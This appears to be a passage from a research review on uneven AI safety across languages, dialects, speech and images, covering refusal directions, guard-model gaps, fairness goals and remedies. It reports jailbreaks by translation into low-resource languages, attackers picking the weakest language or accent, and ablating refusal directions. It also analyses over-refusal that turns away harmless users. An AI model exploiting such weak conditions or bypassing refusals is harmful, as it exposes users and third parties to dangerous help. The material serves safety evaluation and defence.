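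The behaviour of commercial models also suggests a shared mechanism. Zhang and colleagues compared Grok and other models across languages and found that models that refused one kind of harm generally refused the others too. In their main set of requests, the strongest common factor accounted for about seven times as much variation as the next.

If the mechanism is shared, languages may differ in how strongly a harmful request triggers it. Wang's team measured how cleanly the activations for harmful and harmless requests formed two clusters, on a scale where 0 means the clusters overlap and 1 means they are far apart. Llama scored 0.50 in English but only 0.22 in German and 0.23 in Chinese. The team concludes that poor separation is a key reason for failures outside English. But this measure is a poor guide to which languages are unsafe, because Llama scored higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in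 German, yet failed to refuse 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) found a more regular pattern after adding three languages and testing a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. The model failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Separation fell in almost the same order, from 0.36 in English to 0.05 in Bashkir. Adding the English refusal direction reduced the failure rate to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The model could therefore refuse in these languages, but harmful requests rarely triggered a refusal unless the direction was added.

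Refusal directions calculated from Bashkir and Tajik had little effect in any language once Ivanova adjusted for the model's low baseline refusal rate. This is unsurprising, because a model that refuses almost nothing in Bashkir produces few refusals from which to calculate a direction.

Ivanova's main measure counts every answer other than a refusal as compliance, even if it is garbled or irrelevant. In Belarusian, the model failed to refuse 24% of requests, but only 16% counted as successful attacks. The difference could well be larger in Bashkir and Tajik, so some of the apparent loss of safety there may be due to the model misunderstanding requests.

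### Does the model detect the harm?

Kompella and Mahajan (2026) argue in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* that when a model refuses fewer harmful requests outside English, it still detects the harm. They studied Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and Indian languages. In its middle layers, the direction that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests was nearly the same in English as in five Indian languages, with a cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means identical. When the researchers added this direction at every step of writing an answer, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size made the model refuse about 13% of the harmful requests.

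These results also fit a simpler explanation, in which the model detects harm in every language but more weakly outside English. The harm signal in the Indian languages was about 60% to 67% as strong as in English. Strengthening the signal restored refusals, as would be expected if it had been too weak.

Kompella and Mahajan place the failure later, where the model turns the signal into a refusal. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, so in most layers each piece of text passes through only a few of its 128 specialised sub-networks, or experts. In the middle of the network, the ten experts most strongly associated with harm were often the same in English and the Indian languages (an overlap of 0.43, where 1 means identical sets). By the last layer, the overlap was 0.03, about what would be expected by chance. The researchers suggest that refusal could fail in one language because it depends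 on different experts there.

But using different experts does not necessarily change a model's behaviour. Lee and Choi (2026), in *Routing Sensitivity Without Controllability*, found that inserting a word such as "female" into a sentence changed which experts five models used. They then altered the choice of experts to reduce stereotyping. This seemed to change the preferences of only two models, and the text those two wrote showed no significant change. Stereotypes may involve more experts than refusals do, so this result might not apply to safety. Forcing a model to use its English experts on Hindi requests would test Kompella and Mahajan's suggestion more directly.

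### Scarce text and biased scores

A model that has seen little of a dialect may miss a threat in it, or mistake a harmless phrase for one. African American Language, which includes African American English, has more than 30 million speakers. According to Haq and Saldías, Deas and colleagues found that it makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training datasets. The share is this small partly because automatic filters for quality and toxicity remove a disproportionate amount of text written in it.

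Later training can add to the problem if the reward model, which scores the model's answers, is biased too. Haq and Saldías report that Mire and colleagues found reward models were on average 4% less accurate on texts in African American Language and often preferred mainstream English. Training with these scores could teach a model to avoid the dialect.

Neither finding shows an effect on refusals. A reward model that gives lower scores to answers in dialect would mainly train the main model to reply in standard English. It would change refusals only if it also scored them wrongly when users write in dialect. Haq and Saldías's own test gives little evidence of this, since writing the instruction in African American English hardly changed how often Gemma failed to complete a fragment.

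A more direct test could check whether the refusal direction overlaps with the "dialect direction" that weakened models' preference for standard English in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*. The researchers calculated the dialect direction much like the refusal direction, from the difference between activations for African American English and for standard English with the same meaning. If the two directions partly overlapped in the same model, writing in the dialect could by itself move a request towards or away from refusal.

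A shortage of training text in a dialect should also make a model worse at ordinary tasks in that dialect, such as recognising the mood of a post. If the model does these tasks as well in the dialect as in standard English but refuses fewer harmful requests in the dialect, a shortage of safety examples is the likelier cause.

### Words or meaning

A model trained to refuse requests about poisoning might learn to react to the word "poison". Haq and Saldías propose that safety training creates "lexical gates", which particular words open or close. Their best evidence is that Gemma reacted to the word "Black" in a user's biography but barely reacted to African American English without such a label. Qwen reacted to neither, so not every model has such a gate.

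Refusal also seems to depend on more than individual words. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee calculated a direction from spoken requests, then tested it on 47 paraphrases that shared less than 30% of their vocabulary with the originals. On these paraphrases, removing the direction had 75% of its original effect on how strongly the model leaned towards refusing.

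However, the direction may partly reflect how people phrase harmful requests. The harmful requests in the study were natural commands, while the harmless ones followed fixed templates. When Foo and Lee recalculated the direction with naturally worded harmless requests, its effect fell by about three quarters. Dialects can change phrasing without changing meaning, so a model that relies on phrasing could treat the same request differently in another dialect.

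A harmless paraphrase in the same dialect can show whether a particular word caused a refusal. Suppose a model refuses to help someone who writes in African American English that their dog has eaten rat poison. The evaluator rewrites the message in the same dialect, replacing "rat poison" with "them pellets you put down for rats". If the model now helps, it was probably reacting to the word "poison", because the meaning and the dialect are the same. If it still refuses, the evaluator can translate the original message into standard English, keeping "rat poison". If the model then helps, that suggests the dialect itself matters. The evaluator needs several paraphrases because a model's decision can vary between runs.

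### Adding sound and images

Many speech models start as text models that have already had safety training. Developers attach an encoder and train the combined system further. The encoder turns sound into lists of numbers that the language model can process much as it processes words. Adding speech this way can weaken refusals in two ways. The extra training may damage what the model learned about refusing, or the encoder's output may put the model in an internal state unlike those in which it learned to refuse.

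Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) tested these possibilities separately in *Audio Is the Achilles’ Heel*, using models that are now old. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to 350 harmful questions. All three conditions used nearly the same instruction, with the question either typed or spoken.

| Speech model | Original text model, typed | Speech model, typed | Speech model, spoken |
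|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 7.1% | 19.5% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 7.1% | 10.9% | 28.1% |

After developers adapted them for audio, both models became less safe with typed questions and much less safe with spoken ones. Mishearing probably doesn't explain the larger drop in safety with spoken questions, because a model that mishears a question usually gives an irrelevant answer rather than a harmful one. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave harmful answers less than 0.5% of the time to both typed and spoken questions, so adding speech doesn't always make a model less safe. Yang and colleagues suggest that Google may have trained Gemini on several kinds of input from the start. That could explain its low rate of harmful answers, but so could its separate safety filter.

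The team also attached silence or random noise to typed questions. For Qwen-Audio, the share of questions that got at least one harmful answer in five tries changed by up to 33 percentage points. The typed words stayed the same, so neither vocabulary nor mishearing can explain the change.

Even so, speech models seem to refuse through the mechanism they inherit from the text model. Foo and Lee compared how likely a model was to start its answer with a typical refusal, such as "I'm sorry", and with a compliant opening, such as "Sure". For harmful spoken requests, Qwen2.5-Omni's typical odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of refusing. Removing a single direction from a middle layer of the language model lowered them to slightly below even. Removing the equivalent direction where the audio enters the language model changed them by only about 1%. Removing a direction calculated from typed requests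 had 99% of the effect of removing one calculated from speech.

But models that inherit the mechanism can still behave differently. Audio Flamingo 3 refused 68% of the harmful spoken requests and Qwen2.5-Omni refused all of them, although both use the same underlying language model with different audio front ends. The odds for the first word also do not always predict the full answer. Removing the direction turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers but none of those from another model, DeSTA2.5. All the recordings used one synthetic voice reading a text word for word, which may have made speech unusually easy to treat as text.

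Researchers disagree about how speech changes a model's internal state. *SARSteer* (2025) reports that spoken harmful and harmless requests were clearly separate at every layer of Qwen2-Audio, whereas typed ones overlapped in the early layers. Yang's team found a narrower boundary for speech than for text in the last layer of the same model. Both findings are weak evidence because they rely on reducing thousands of dimensions to a two-dimensional picture, which can distort distances. *SARSteer* also concludes that activations from speech cannot be used to steer a model towards refusal. Foo and Lee's results suggest that they can in Qwen2.5-Omni, where adding a direction calculated from speech made the model lean strongly towards refusing harmless requests.

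For images, the best evidence is the experiment in which blocking MiMo-VL-7B's access to a blank picture restored its refusals. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports another problem, that dangerous details in pictures have too little effect on the computation that produces refusals.

### Testing for misrecognition

Misrecognising a request can make a model look safer or less safe. In Yang's test, SALMONN-7B gave harmful answers to 24% of typed requests, compared with 40% for the text model it was built on. The rate was lower because SALMONN-7B gave irrelevant answers, which the judge counted as harmless.

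Evaluators usually compare the model's response to a recording with its response to an accurate typed transcript. If the model refuses the transcript but not the recording, it may have misheard the request. But typing the request also removes the sound, so the result would be the same if the audio had shifted the model's internal state. To separate these causes, the evaluator can ask the model to transcribe the recording, then send it that transcript as text with any mistakes left in.

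| What the model receives | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| An accurate transcript | 90% |
| The model's own transcript | 87% |
| An accurate transcript and a silent recording | 82% |
| The original recording | 75% |

The refusal rate is 15 percentage points lower for the recording than for the accurate transcript. Misheard words account for about 3 points, and the presence of any audio for about 8. If these effects add up, the remaining 4 points come from something else in the speech, such as the accent or the speaker's tone. But the model's transcript is an approximation of what it heard when answering, and some speech models answer a question when asked to transcribe it.

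A similar test works for written languages. The evaluator asks the model to translate a harmful Yoruba request into English, then sends it the translation. If the model helps with the original but refuses its own translation, it could understand the request, and the problem is more likely to be in its refusals. If the translation has lost the harmful purpose, it is more likely that the model misunderstood the request.

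### Why some models become stricter and others looser

None of the five causes explains all the results. A shortage of safety examples outside English should make models less safe in other languages, but Grok was less safe in English than in Bengali. Misunderstanding was too rare to explain the difference. A possible explanation is that developers also train models to be helpful mostly in English. If helpfulness carries over to Bengali less well than refusal does, Grok will be stricter in Bengali. Comparing how often Grok refuses harmless requests in the two languages would help test this.

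A shift in internal state can move refusals in either direction. As a simplification, suppose a model refuses when

h · r > t

where h is its internal state, r is the refusal direction and t is a fixed threshold. The product h · r measures how far the state lies along the refusal direction. If a blank image changes the state by Δ, the left-hand side changes by Δ · r. This is positive when the image pushes the state towards refusal and negative when it pushes the state away. Nothing in the training of most models controls which it will be, so two similar models can react in opposite ways. A blank image made one version of LLaVA-1.5 stricter and another looser, although both came from the same project.

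These causes can also offset each other. A model with little safety training in a language may refuse fewer harmful requests, but if it also understands the language poorly, as Qwen3 32B did with Yoruba, many of its answers will be useless.

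## Who is harmed by uneven safety, and who can exploit it?

Uneven safety can harm ordinary users in two ways. A model may refuse them or serve them badly (exclusionary harm, in Haq and Saldías's terms), or it may give them answers that it withholds from other people (exposure harm). Uneven safety also helps people who want to misuse a model, because they can look for the condition in which it refuses least.

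### A caller with a health question

Suppose a woman in San Francisco calls an AI health line and says in Hindi that she has had a headache and blurred vision for two weeks. The advice she gets could depend on her language even if the model interprets every word correctly.

In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash a written description of such symptoms in six languages, 30 times in each. The model recommended the emergency room in 30% of the English runs and in none of the Hindi or Japanese runs. Yet it rated the symptoms about equally severe in every language, from 7.7 to 8.0 out of 10.

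Wong attributes this to the model inferring the patient's country from the language and following that country's medical practice. The rate in Hindi rose to 73.3% when the prompt placed the patient in the United States, and the rate in English fell to zero when the prompt placed the patient in Mumbai. The Hindi advice might therefore suit someone in Delhi, but not the caller in San Francisco.

Wong suggests telling the model where the patient is. This would help the caller, but the advice would still differ between languages. For a patient in the United States, the model recommended the emergency room in 96.7% of the Chinese runs and 40.0% of the English ones. The study covers one model and one set of symptoms, and no doctor judged which advice was right.

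How a patient tells the story can matter too. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) used a model to retell each of 1,000 medical exam cases in the voice of a clinician, a patient under financial strain, and a patient who talks about family and tradition. Twelve open models made 26% more errors with the patients' versions than with the clinician's. In one case, a patient with dementia denied hallucinating by saying "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Most of the models then wrongly chose a form of dementia known for visual hallucinations, although most had chosen correctly from the clinician's version. The patients' versions were longer and the retelling model wrote them with more random settings, so the patients' voice may not be the only cause of the extra errors.

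Differences between languages are not always clear. *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* tested three chatbots on questions from people with diabetes. Answers were harmful or contradicted medical guidelines 13.8% of the time in Arabic and 8.0% in English, but the difference was not statistically significant. ChatGPT did better in Arabic.

### A teenager asking about self-harm

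Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot in Urdu that he wants to hurt himself. If the chatbot's safeguards are weaker in Urdu, it might give him dangerous details that it would withhold from a teenager writing in English.

No published study appears to have tested this case directly. The closest is *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, for which Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) wrote 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. A judge model scored the answers of 13 models from 1 to 5 for safety, emotional support and suitability for a child. In English, every model averaged between 2.74 and 3.31. In Urdu, the small model Llama-3.2-3B averaged 1.27, and 1.10 on questions about self-harm and mental health. Gemma 4 31B averaged 3.34 in Urdu, so the risk to an Urdu speaker depends heavily on which model a company has chosen.

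A model can score low without giving dangerous details. Even in English, 83.8% of the answers about self-harm were refusals without adequate guidance. The questions did not mention that a child was asking, which partly excuses these answers, but a bare refusal is also a poor answer to an adult in distress. Such a refusal can itself cause harm, which a test that counts every refusal as safe will not detect.

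*Between Help and Harm*, a study of mental health crises, recommends that chatbots respond with similar competence and safety in different languages and keep up-to-date lists of local helplines. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a research review, warns that giving a phone number is not enough. In interviews it describes with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis, none reported calling a crisis line the chatbot had suggested. It also found no research that followed young people over time, so nobody knows how often chatbot answers change what happens to them.

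Speakers of the same group of languages can face both kinds of harm. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages. Some models refused harmless requests in low-resource scripts, while others let unsafe answers through. The verdicts agreed across languages for 12.8% of prompts, but a figure this low doesn't necessarily mean that verdicts varied widely. If all 12 languages had to agree, a model that gave its usual verdict 84% of the time in each language would score about the same.

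### An attacker can choose the weakest condition

An attacker can choose the language, accent and phone line that make a model most likely to comply with an unsafe request, whereas ordinary users seldom choose their accent or phone line. The average rate of unsafe compliance can therefore badly understate the risk of deliberate misuse.

Suppose 95% of harmful requests arrive in typed standard English, where the model complies with 2% of them. The other 5% arrive in a weaker condition, where it complies with 20%. The average is

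0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%.

An attacker who finds the weaker condition faces a system that fails 20% of the time. The average failure rate holds only while the mix of conditions stays the same. If every attacker switched to the weaker condition, the average would rise to 20% without any change to the model.

The average can also lead a developer to fix the wrong problem.

| | Unsafe in typed English | Unsafe in the weak condition | Average | Attacker's best chance |
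|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 2% | 20% | 2.9% | 20% |
| After halving the rate in English | 1% | 20% | 1.95% | 20% |
| After halving the rate in the weak condition | 2% | 10% | 2.4% | 10% |

Improving English lowers the average more, but does nothing to stop an attacker who can switch.

An attacker needs the model to comply and to give an answer that works, so the condition with the fewest refusals is not always the most useful to them. The risk is greatest in conditions where the model understands requests well but often fails to refuse harmful ones.

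One objection is that capable attackers gain little by switching to another language or dialect, because their attacks already work without the switch. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) concludes that simply translating a harmful request is no longer an effective way past safeguards, but a stronger kind of attack succeeded in English more than half the time on every model tested. Xu's automated search worked about as well in standard Mandarin as in the dialects.

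This is a good argument about skilled attackers, but most people who misuse a model are probably not skilled. Suppose 1,000 people each make one attempt, and ten of them know a method that works in any language. At the rates above, the other 990 would get about 20 unsafe answers in typed English and 198 in the weak condition. Translation is free, takes no expertise, and still works on some models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 in Yoruba.

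The objection also leaves out people who are not attacking anything. The teenager writing in Urdu is not trying to exploit weaker safeguards, and the existence of better attacks does not protect him. Tests with machine translation also may not show how well a model protects fluent speakers. In the same study of low-resource languages, human translators raised the attacks' success rate by 28.6% in isiXhosa and 30.6% in isiZulu.

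### When stricter refusal turns people away

When a model's safeguards are weaker in some conditions, such as a particular dialect or accent, the quickest fix is to make the model refuse more readily there. This may reduce misuse, but it can also deny service to the people who normally speak that way.

Suppose the model in the example refuses 98% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones in typed English, but 80% and 10% in the weak condition. Its separation (d′) is 3.70 in English and 2.12 in the weak condition. If the developer changes only the refusal threshold so that the model refuses 98% of harmful requests in the weak condition, the model will also refuse 47% of harmless ones.

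Harmless requests also greatly outnumber harmful ones. If 10 of every 10,000 requests in the weak condition are harmful, the stricter threshold prevents about two unsafe answers and blocks about 3,700 more harmless requests. That might be worthwhile to prevent help with a biological weapon, but hardly to prevent help with petty fraud. A developer could therefore apply the stricter threshold only to the most dangerous subjects.

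More frequent refusals in one dialect also burden the people who grew up speaking it more than they burden attackers. An attacker can try another dialect, but those speakers usually can't switch so easily. Voice agents' identity checks over the telephone involve a similar trade-off.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* gives evidence of this trade-off in systems that detect hate speech. (Its authors founded or advise a company that develops systems for detecting online harm.) In English, one system, a simple list of offensive words, flagged 52.7% of harmless sentences that resembled hate and missed 60.7% of hateful sentences without slurs or profanity. In Arabic, it flagged only 4.3% of the harmless sentences but missed all the hateful ones. Across 11 languages, the list tended to miss fewer hateful sentences where it flagged more harmless ones.

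But fairness and security don't always conflict. PolyGuard, a guard model, flagged a larger share of harmless sentences in Arabic (69.0%) than in any other language, and also missed a larger share of hateful ones (15.9%) than in any other language except Hindi written in Latin letters. Native speakers told the same hateful and harmless Arabic sentences apart fairly well, so a better system could reduce both errors. Moving only the threshold for flagging would reduce one error and increase the other.

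### Equal rates or a minimum standard

People who agree that a model should treat everyone fairly may still disagree about what should be equal. The table applies several goals to the same example.

| Goal | English: harmful refused | English: harmless refused | Weak condition: harmful refused | Weak condition: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (today) | 98% | 5% | 80% | 10% |
| Equal refusal rates overall | 98% | 5% | 68% | 5% |
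| Equal refusals of harmful requests | 98% | 5% | 98% | 47% |
| Equal error rates of both kinds | 80% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Minimum standard (at least 90% and at most 10%) | 98% | 5% | 90% | 10% |

Equal refusal rates, which fairness researchers call demographic parity, are easy to measure because nobody has to label the requests as harmful or harmless. But in this example they leave people in the weak condition more exposed than before. They are also the wrong goal if attackers mostly use one condition, because a model that works properly should then refuse more requests there.

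Equal error rates come closer to the ideal that a model makes the same decision whenever the meaning is the same. But unless the model improves in the weak condition, matching both error rates requires making it worse in English. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this "levelling down" in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They argue that it harms the better-served group without benefiting anyone, and that developers rarely have the evidence to justify it.

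Singh and colleagues found that telling models to ignore how a patient spoke narrowed the accuracy gap between clinical and patients' versions of the account by 14%, but only because accuracy on the clinical versions fell by 1.3 percentage points. Accuracy on the patients' versions hardly changed. Having the models first rewrite the patient's account in clinical language halved the gap, mostly by raising accuracy on the patients' versions by 3.9 points, although the models sometimes invented details when rewriting.

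Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "minimum rate constraints", which require a system to reach an acceptable standard for every group. In the example, refusing at least 90% of harmful requests and at most 10% of harmless ones is possible only with a separation of at least 2.56. The separation in the weak condition is only 2.12, so no threshold meets both targets and the developer has to improve the model to meet them.

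A minimum standard lets English speakers keep a large advantage, and a developer could set it low enough that every language already passes. But it suits the security problem better than the other goals do. If the model refuses at least 90% of harmful requests in every condition, it fails on no more than 10%, whichever condition an attacker chooses. Developers can meet the standard first and then narrow the remaining gap, provided they don't do so by making the model perform worse in English.

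### Legal duties

Some US rules address language, but none of those below sets a standard for an AI model's refusals. Federal health care regulations (eCFR) require covered providers to offer a qualified interpreter when a patient is entitled to interpretation. If a provider uses machine translation for text where accuracy is essential, a qualified human translator must review the translation. A live chat leaves little time for that review. The cited provisions also do not make clear whether a model that writes its own answer in Hindi is translating.

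HHS, the US health department, says in its guidance on the same rule that providers must take "reasonable steps to provide meaningful access" for people with limited English. It also names dialect variation as a factor in accurate interpretation.

California's Unruh Civil Rights Act covers businesses more generally, requiring them to give customers full and equal service regardless of characteristics such as race and national origin. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 600* (2015) added primary language to those characteristics. Under the bill, businesses do not have to provide services in languages other than English unless another law requires it, so a company can offer a chatbot only in English without breaking this law.

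The Act does not mention accent. But it also protects people whom a business perceives to have a listed characteristic, and an accent can make someone seem to have a particular national origin or first language. The Act's text does not settle whether a voice agent breaks the law if it unintentionally serves callers with some accents less well.

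## Do more safety training and separate filters close the gaps?

Developers can retrain a model, add a separate filter, or improve the input before it reaches the model. Any of these can lower the rate of unsafe answers in a neglected language or dialect, but so can refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Testers can tell which has happened only by also checking how often harmless requests are refused.

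### Safety examples in more languages

The obvious remedy for a model that has had few safety examples outside English is to supply more. Harmful examples are hard to produce in bulk, because the models that could translate them often refuse. *How I Aligned Your Model* used templates to avoid these refusals. A model replaced the harmful words in an English request with labelled gaps, translated the rest, and filled the gaps in the new language. A template like "How do I get [item] into [place] without anyone noticing?" could then produce a harmful request about poison and a dog's bowl, or a harmless one about a birthday cake and an office kitchen.

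They trained small open models to refuse the harmful versions and answer the harmless ones, then trained them again on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows results on a separate set of requests in up to 60 languages. The values of d′ and c are rough because every answer that was not unsafe was counted as a refusal, even when the model had misunderstood the request.

| Model | Training | Harmful requests answered unsafely | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
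|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Before | 10.3% | 10.3% | 2.53 | 0.00 |
| | After | 1.4% | 6.3% | 3.73 | −0.33 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Before | 2.3% | 23.2% | 2.73 | −0.63 |
| | After | 1.3% | 6.0% | 3.78 | −0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before | 15.9% | 4.5% | 2.69 | 0.35 |
| | After | 2.0% | 5.3% | 3.67 | −0.22 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Before | 21.5% | 2.7% | 2.72 | 0.57 |
| | After | 2.9% | 19.8% | 2.74 | −0.52 |

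Three of the models became much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Olmo's unsafe rate fell just as sharply, but its separation of the two kinds of request hardly changed, so it had mostly learned to refuse more. On requests from the same collection as the training examples, Olmo's separation rose from 2.90 to 3.50. It may have learned to recognise harmful requests like those in that collection better than harmful requests in general.

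The gains were almost as large in languages with no training examples. The main drawback was that scores on a test of school mathematics problems fell by 7 to 16 percentage points. Llama's refusal rate on another test of supposedly harmless requests also rose from 4.6% to 24.8%, although the judge rated about 20% of those requests as harmful, so some of the new refusals may have been right.

Safety training seems to need harmless examples as well as harmful ones. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) trained SEA-Lion, a model for Southeast Asian languages, on prompts built from Singlish forum posts. Before training, it refused 9.3% of the harmful prompts and 0.2% of the harmless ones. After two stages of training, it refused 99.6% and 1.0%. When the researchers left the harmless prompts out of the second stage, it still refused 99.3% of the harmful prompts, but also 30.6%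 of the harmless ones, giving a d′ of about 3.0 instead of 5.0. A method that used only harmful prompts throughout did worse still. The model refused 69.4% of the harmless prompts and separated harmful from harmless less well than before training.

These figures are probably best-case, because the test posts came from the same forums as the training posts. The comparison between training with and without harmless prompts is still fair, and it suggests that adding only refusals in a new dialect will mostly lower the model's threshold for refusing, so that it refuses more harmless prompts too.

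It is less clear how much the training examples need to vary by language. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, retrained two Llama models to refuse after other developers had removed their refusal mechanism. After training in English only, the 70-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 19.8% of harmful requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. After training in 12 European languages, the figures were 1.5% and 0.7%.

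The researchers conclude that English-only training is insufficient, but the results for their smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters, do not support this. It averaged 2.5% after English-only training and 3.5% after training in all 12 languages. The English-only models also had a twelfth as many examples, so the larger model's improvement could come from having more data as well as more languages. After English-only training, the smaller model did reply in the wrong language much more often to users of German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The main safety test contained only harmful requests, so it cannot show whether either model got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

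Badly chosen training examples can make a model less safe. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes an attempt to teach open models to refuse by imitating OpenAI's o1-mini. The success rate of attacks rose by up to 16.6 percentage points, apparently because some of the imitated refusals were ambiguous. Removing those examples reduced the damage.

Training can also replace broken or irrelevant replies, which are safe only by accident, with real refusals. The unsafe rate does not show this improvement. After Azime and colleagues trained the small model Tiny Aya Earth on African-language requests and suitable answers, it gave fewer broken or irrelevant replies and more proper refusals. Its score for labelling requests as safe or unsafe also rose from 75.5% to 86.8%.

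### Filters with gaps of their own

A guard model is a separate classifier that checks requests or answers for harmful content. It can be small, and it can protect any model without retraining that model. *LionGuard 2* (2025), a guard model for Singapore's languages, runs on ordinary processors and takes less than two minutes to retrain. But guard models also learn from examples, so they can have the same kinds of gaps as the models they protect.

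Researchers documented this problem before chatbots were common. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* recounts that in 2019 Sap and colleagues found that features of African American English were associated with toxicity in popular hate speech datasets. Classifiers trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive. Later work traced part of the problem to the annotators, since those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

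Recent filters do not all err in that direction. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested filters for image generators on 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless picture descriptions, in standard American English and in machine translations into five other varieties. The table shows how often one open filter, NSFW-T, flagged them. Here d′ and c describe flagging instead of refusal.

| Variety | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | d′ | c |
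|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 71.6% | 15.6% | 1.58 | 0.22 |
| African American English | 88.1% | 32.4% | 1.64 | −0.36 |
| Chicano English | 76.1% | 43.8% | 0.87 | −0.28 |
| Singlish | 74.1% | 21.3% | 1.44 | 0.08 |
| Indian English | 69.4% | 15.7% | 1.51 | 0.25 |
| Jamaican English | 73.2% | 8.0% | 2.02 | 0.39 |

The NSFW-T filter flagged twice as many harmless descriptions in African American English as in standard English, but it also caught more of the harmful ones. It distinguished harmful from harmless descriptions about equally well in both, so a different threshold for African American English would remove most of the disparity. The filter was worse at making this distinction in Chicano English, which changing the threshold would not fix.

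OpenAI's moderation service made the opposite error. It flagged almost none of the harmless descriptions but missed most of the harmful ones, catching 30.0% in standard English, 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English. It also caught fewer in Bavarian (24.1%) than in standard German (31.9%).

Unfamiliar spelling does not explain these results. Kim and colleagues added random typing errors to the standard English text until its numerical representation had changed as much as it did when the text was translated into each dialect. These errors barely changed NSFW-T's false alarm rate. However, no native speakers checked the translations, which may therefore exaggerate some dialect features.

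The gaps can be much larger across languages. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 filters on the same texts in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. It scored each filter by F1, which combines the share of harmful texts the filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

| Filter | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Guardrail | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |
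| WildGuard | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3Guard | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |

The lowest scores show that Amazon's filter missed practically every harmful text in Chinese and Tamil. The high scores are less informative, because 76.6% of the texts were harmful, so a filter that flagged everything would have an F1 score of about 87. F1 therefore cannot show whether Qwen3Guard distinguishes harmful from harmless Tamil or flags most of it. About a fifth of the texts came from a search for mistakes by five particular filters, including Amazon's, which makes those five look worse.

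The filters raise false alarms. Singaporeans say "jump down MRT track", a reference to the city's railway, to express frustration, but most of the filters treated the phrase as a serious sign of self-harm. A person complaining about work could then receive a crisis message or no answer.

In the ten African languages of *AFRIGUARD*, guard models did worse than general-purpose models. Azime and colleagues found that the Llama Guard models and WildGuard mostly missed harm, while the other guard models mostly flagged harmless requests. Strong results in English are a poor guide to performance in African languages, and *UbuntuGuard* (2026) calls them a "deceptive ceiling".

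More varied training can reduce these gaps, sometimes with few examples. Kim and colleagues trained a filter with the same design as NSFW-T on standard English alone. Its false alarm rate in the dialects differed from its rate in standard English by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When 1% of the training text (about 40 descriptions) was in dialect, the difference fell to 0.1 points. But the task was probably too easy, because the harmful and harmless descriptions came from different collections and the filters may have learned to tell the collections apart.

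Azime's team trained a guard model with only 270 million parameters on English and African-language examples, and it performed about as well as models up to 30 times its size. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports that its F1 score for requests was only about 0.01 lower in ten Indian languages than in English after training on all of them. *CREST* (2025) did well in French, Italian and Portuguese without training examples in those languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) translates each harmful request together with a harmless counterpart, which should help the filter learn the difference in every language.

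### Translating or transcribing before checking

A developer with a good English filter might translate every request into English and check the translation. If someone asks in Zulu how to poison a neighbour's dog without getting caught, and the filter does not recognise the request as harmful in Zulu, it could check the English version instead.

| Translation | What the filter does |
|---|---|
| "How can I poison my neighbour's dog without getting caught?" | Blocks the request |
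| "How can I feed my neighbour's dog without getting caught?" | Lets the request through |

In the second case, the main model may help with the poisoning if it gets the original Zulu and understands it. If it gets the translation, it will probably suggest asking the neighbour first, and the answer will be safe by accident.

Whether translation helps overall depends on how often the harmful meaning survives. Let p be that share, and suppose the filter catches a share e of harmful requests in accurate English, a share f when the translation has lost the harm, and a share g in the original language. Translating first catches more when

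p > (g − f) / (e − f).

With e at 90% and f at 5%, a filter that catches half of the harmful requests in Zulu benefits if p is above 53%, while one that already catches 85% benefits only if p is above 94%. Checking both versions and blocking a request if either is flagged would catch more harm but also cause more false alarms.

Chua and colleagues report that most standard translation models either soften toxic text or mistranslate local slang, so translation errors are likely to fall on the harmful words that matter most for filtering.

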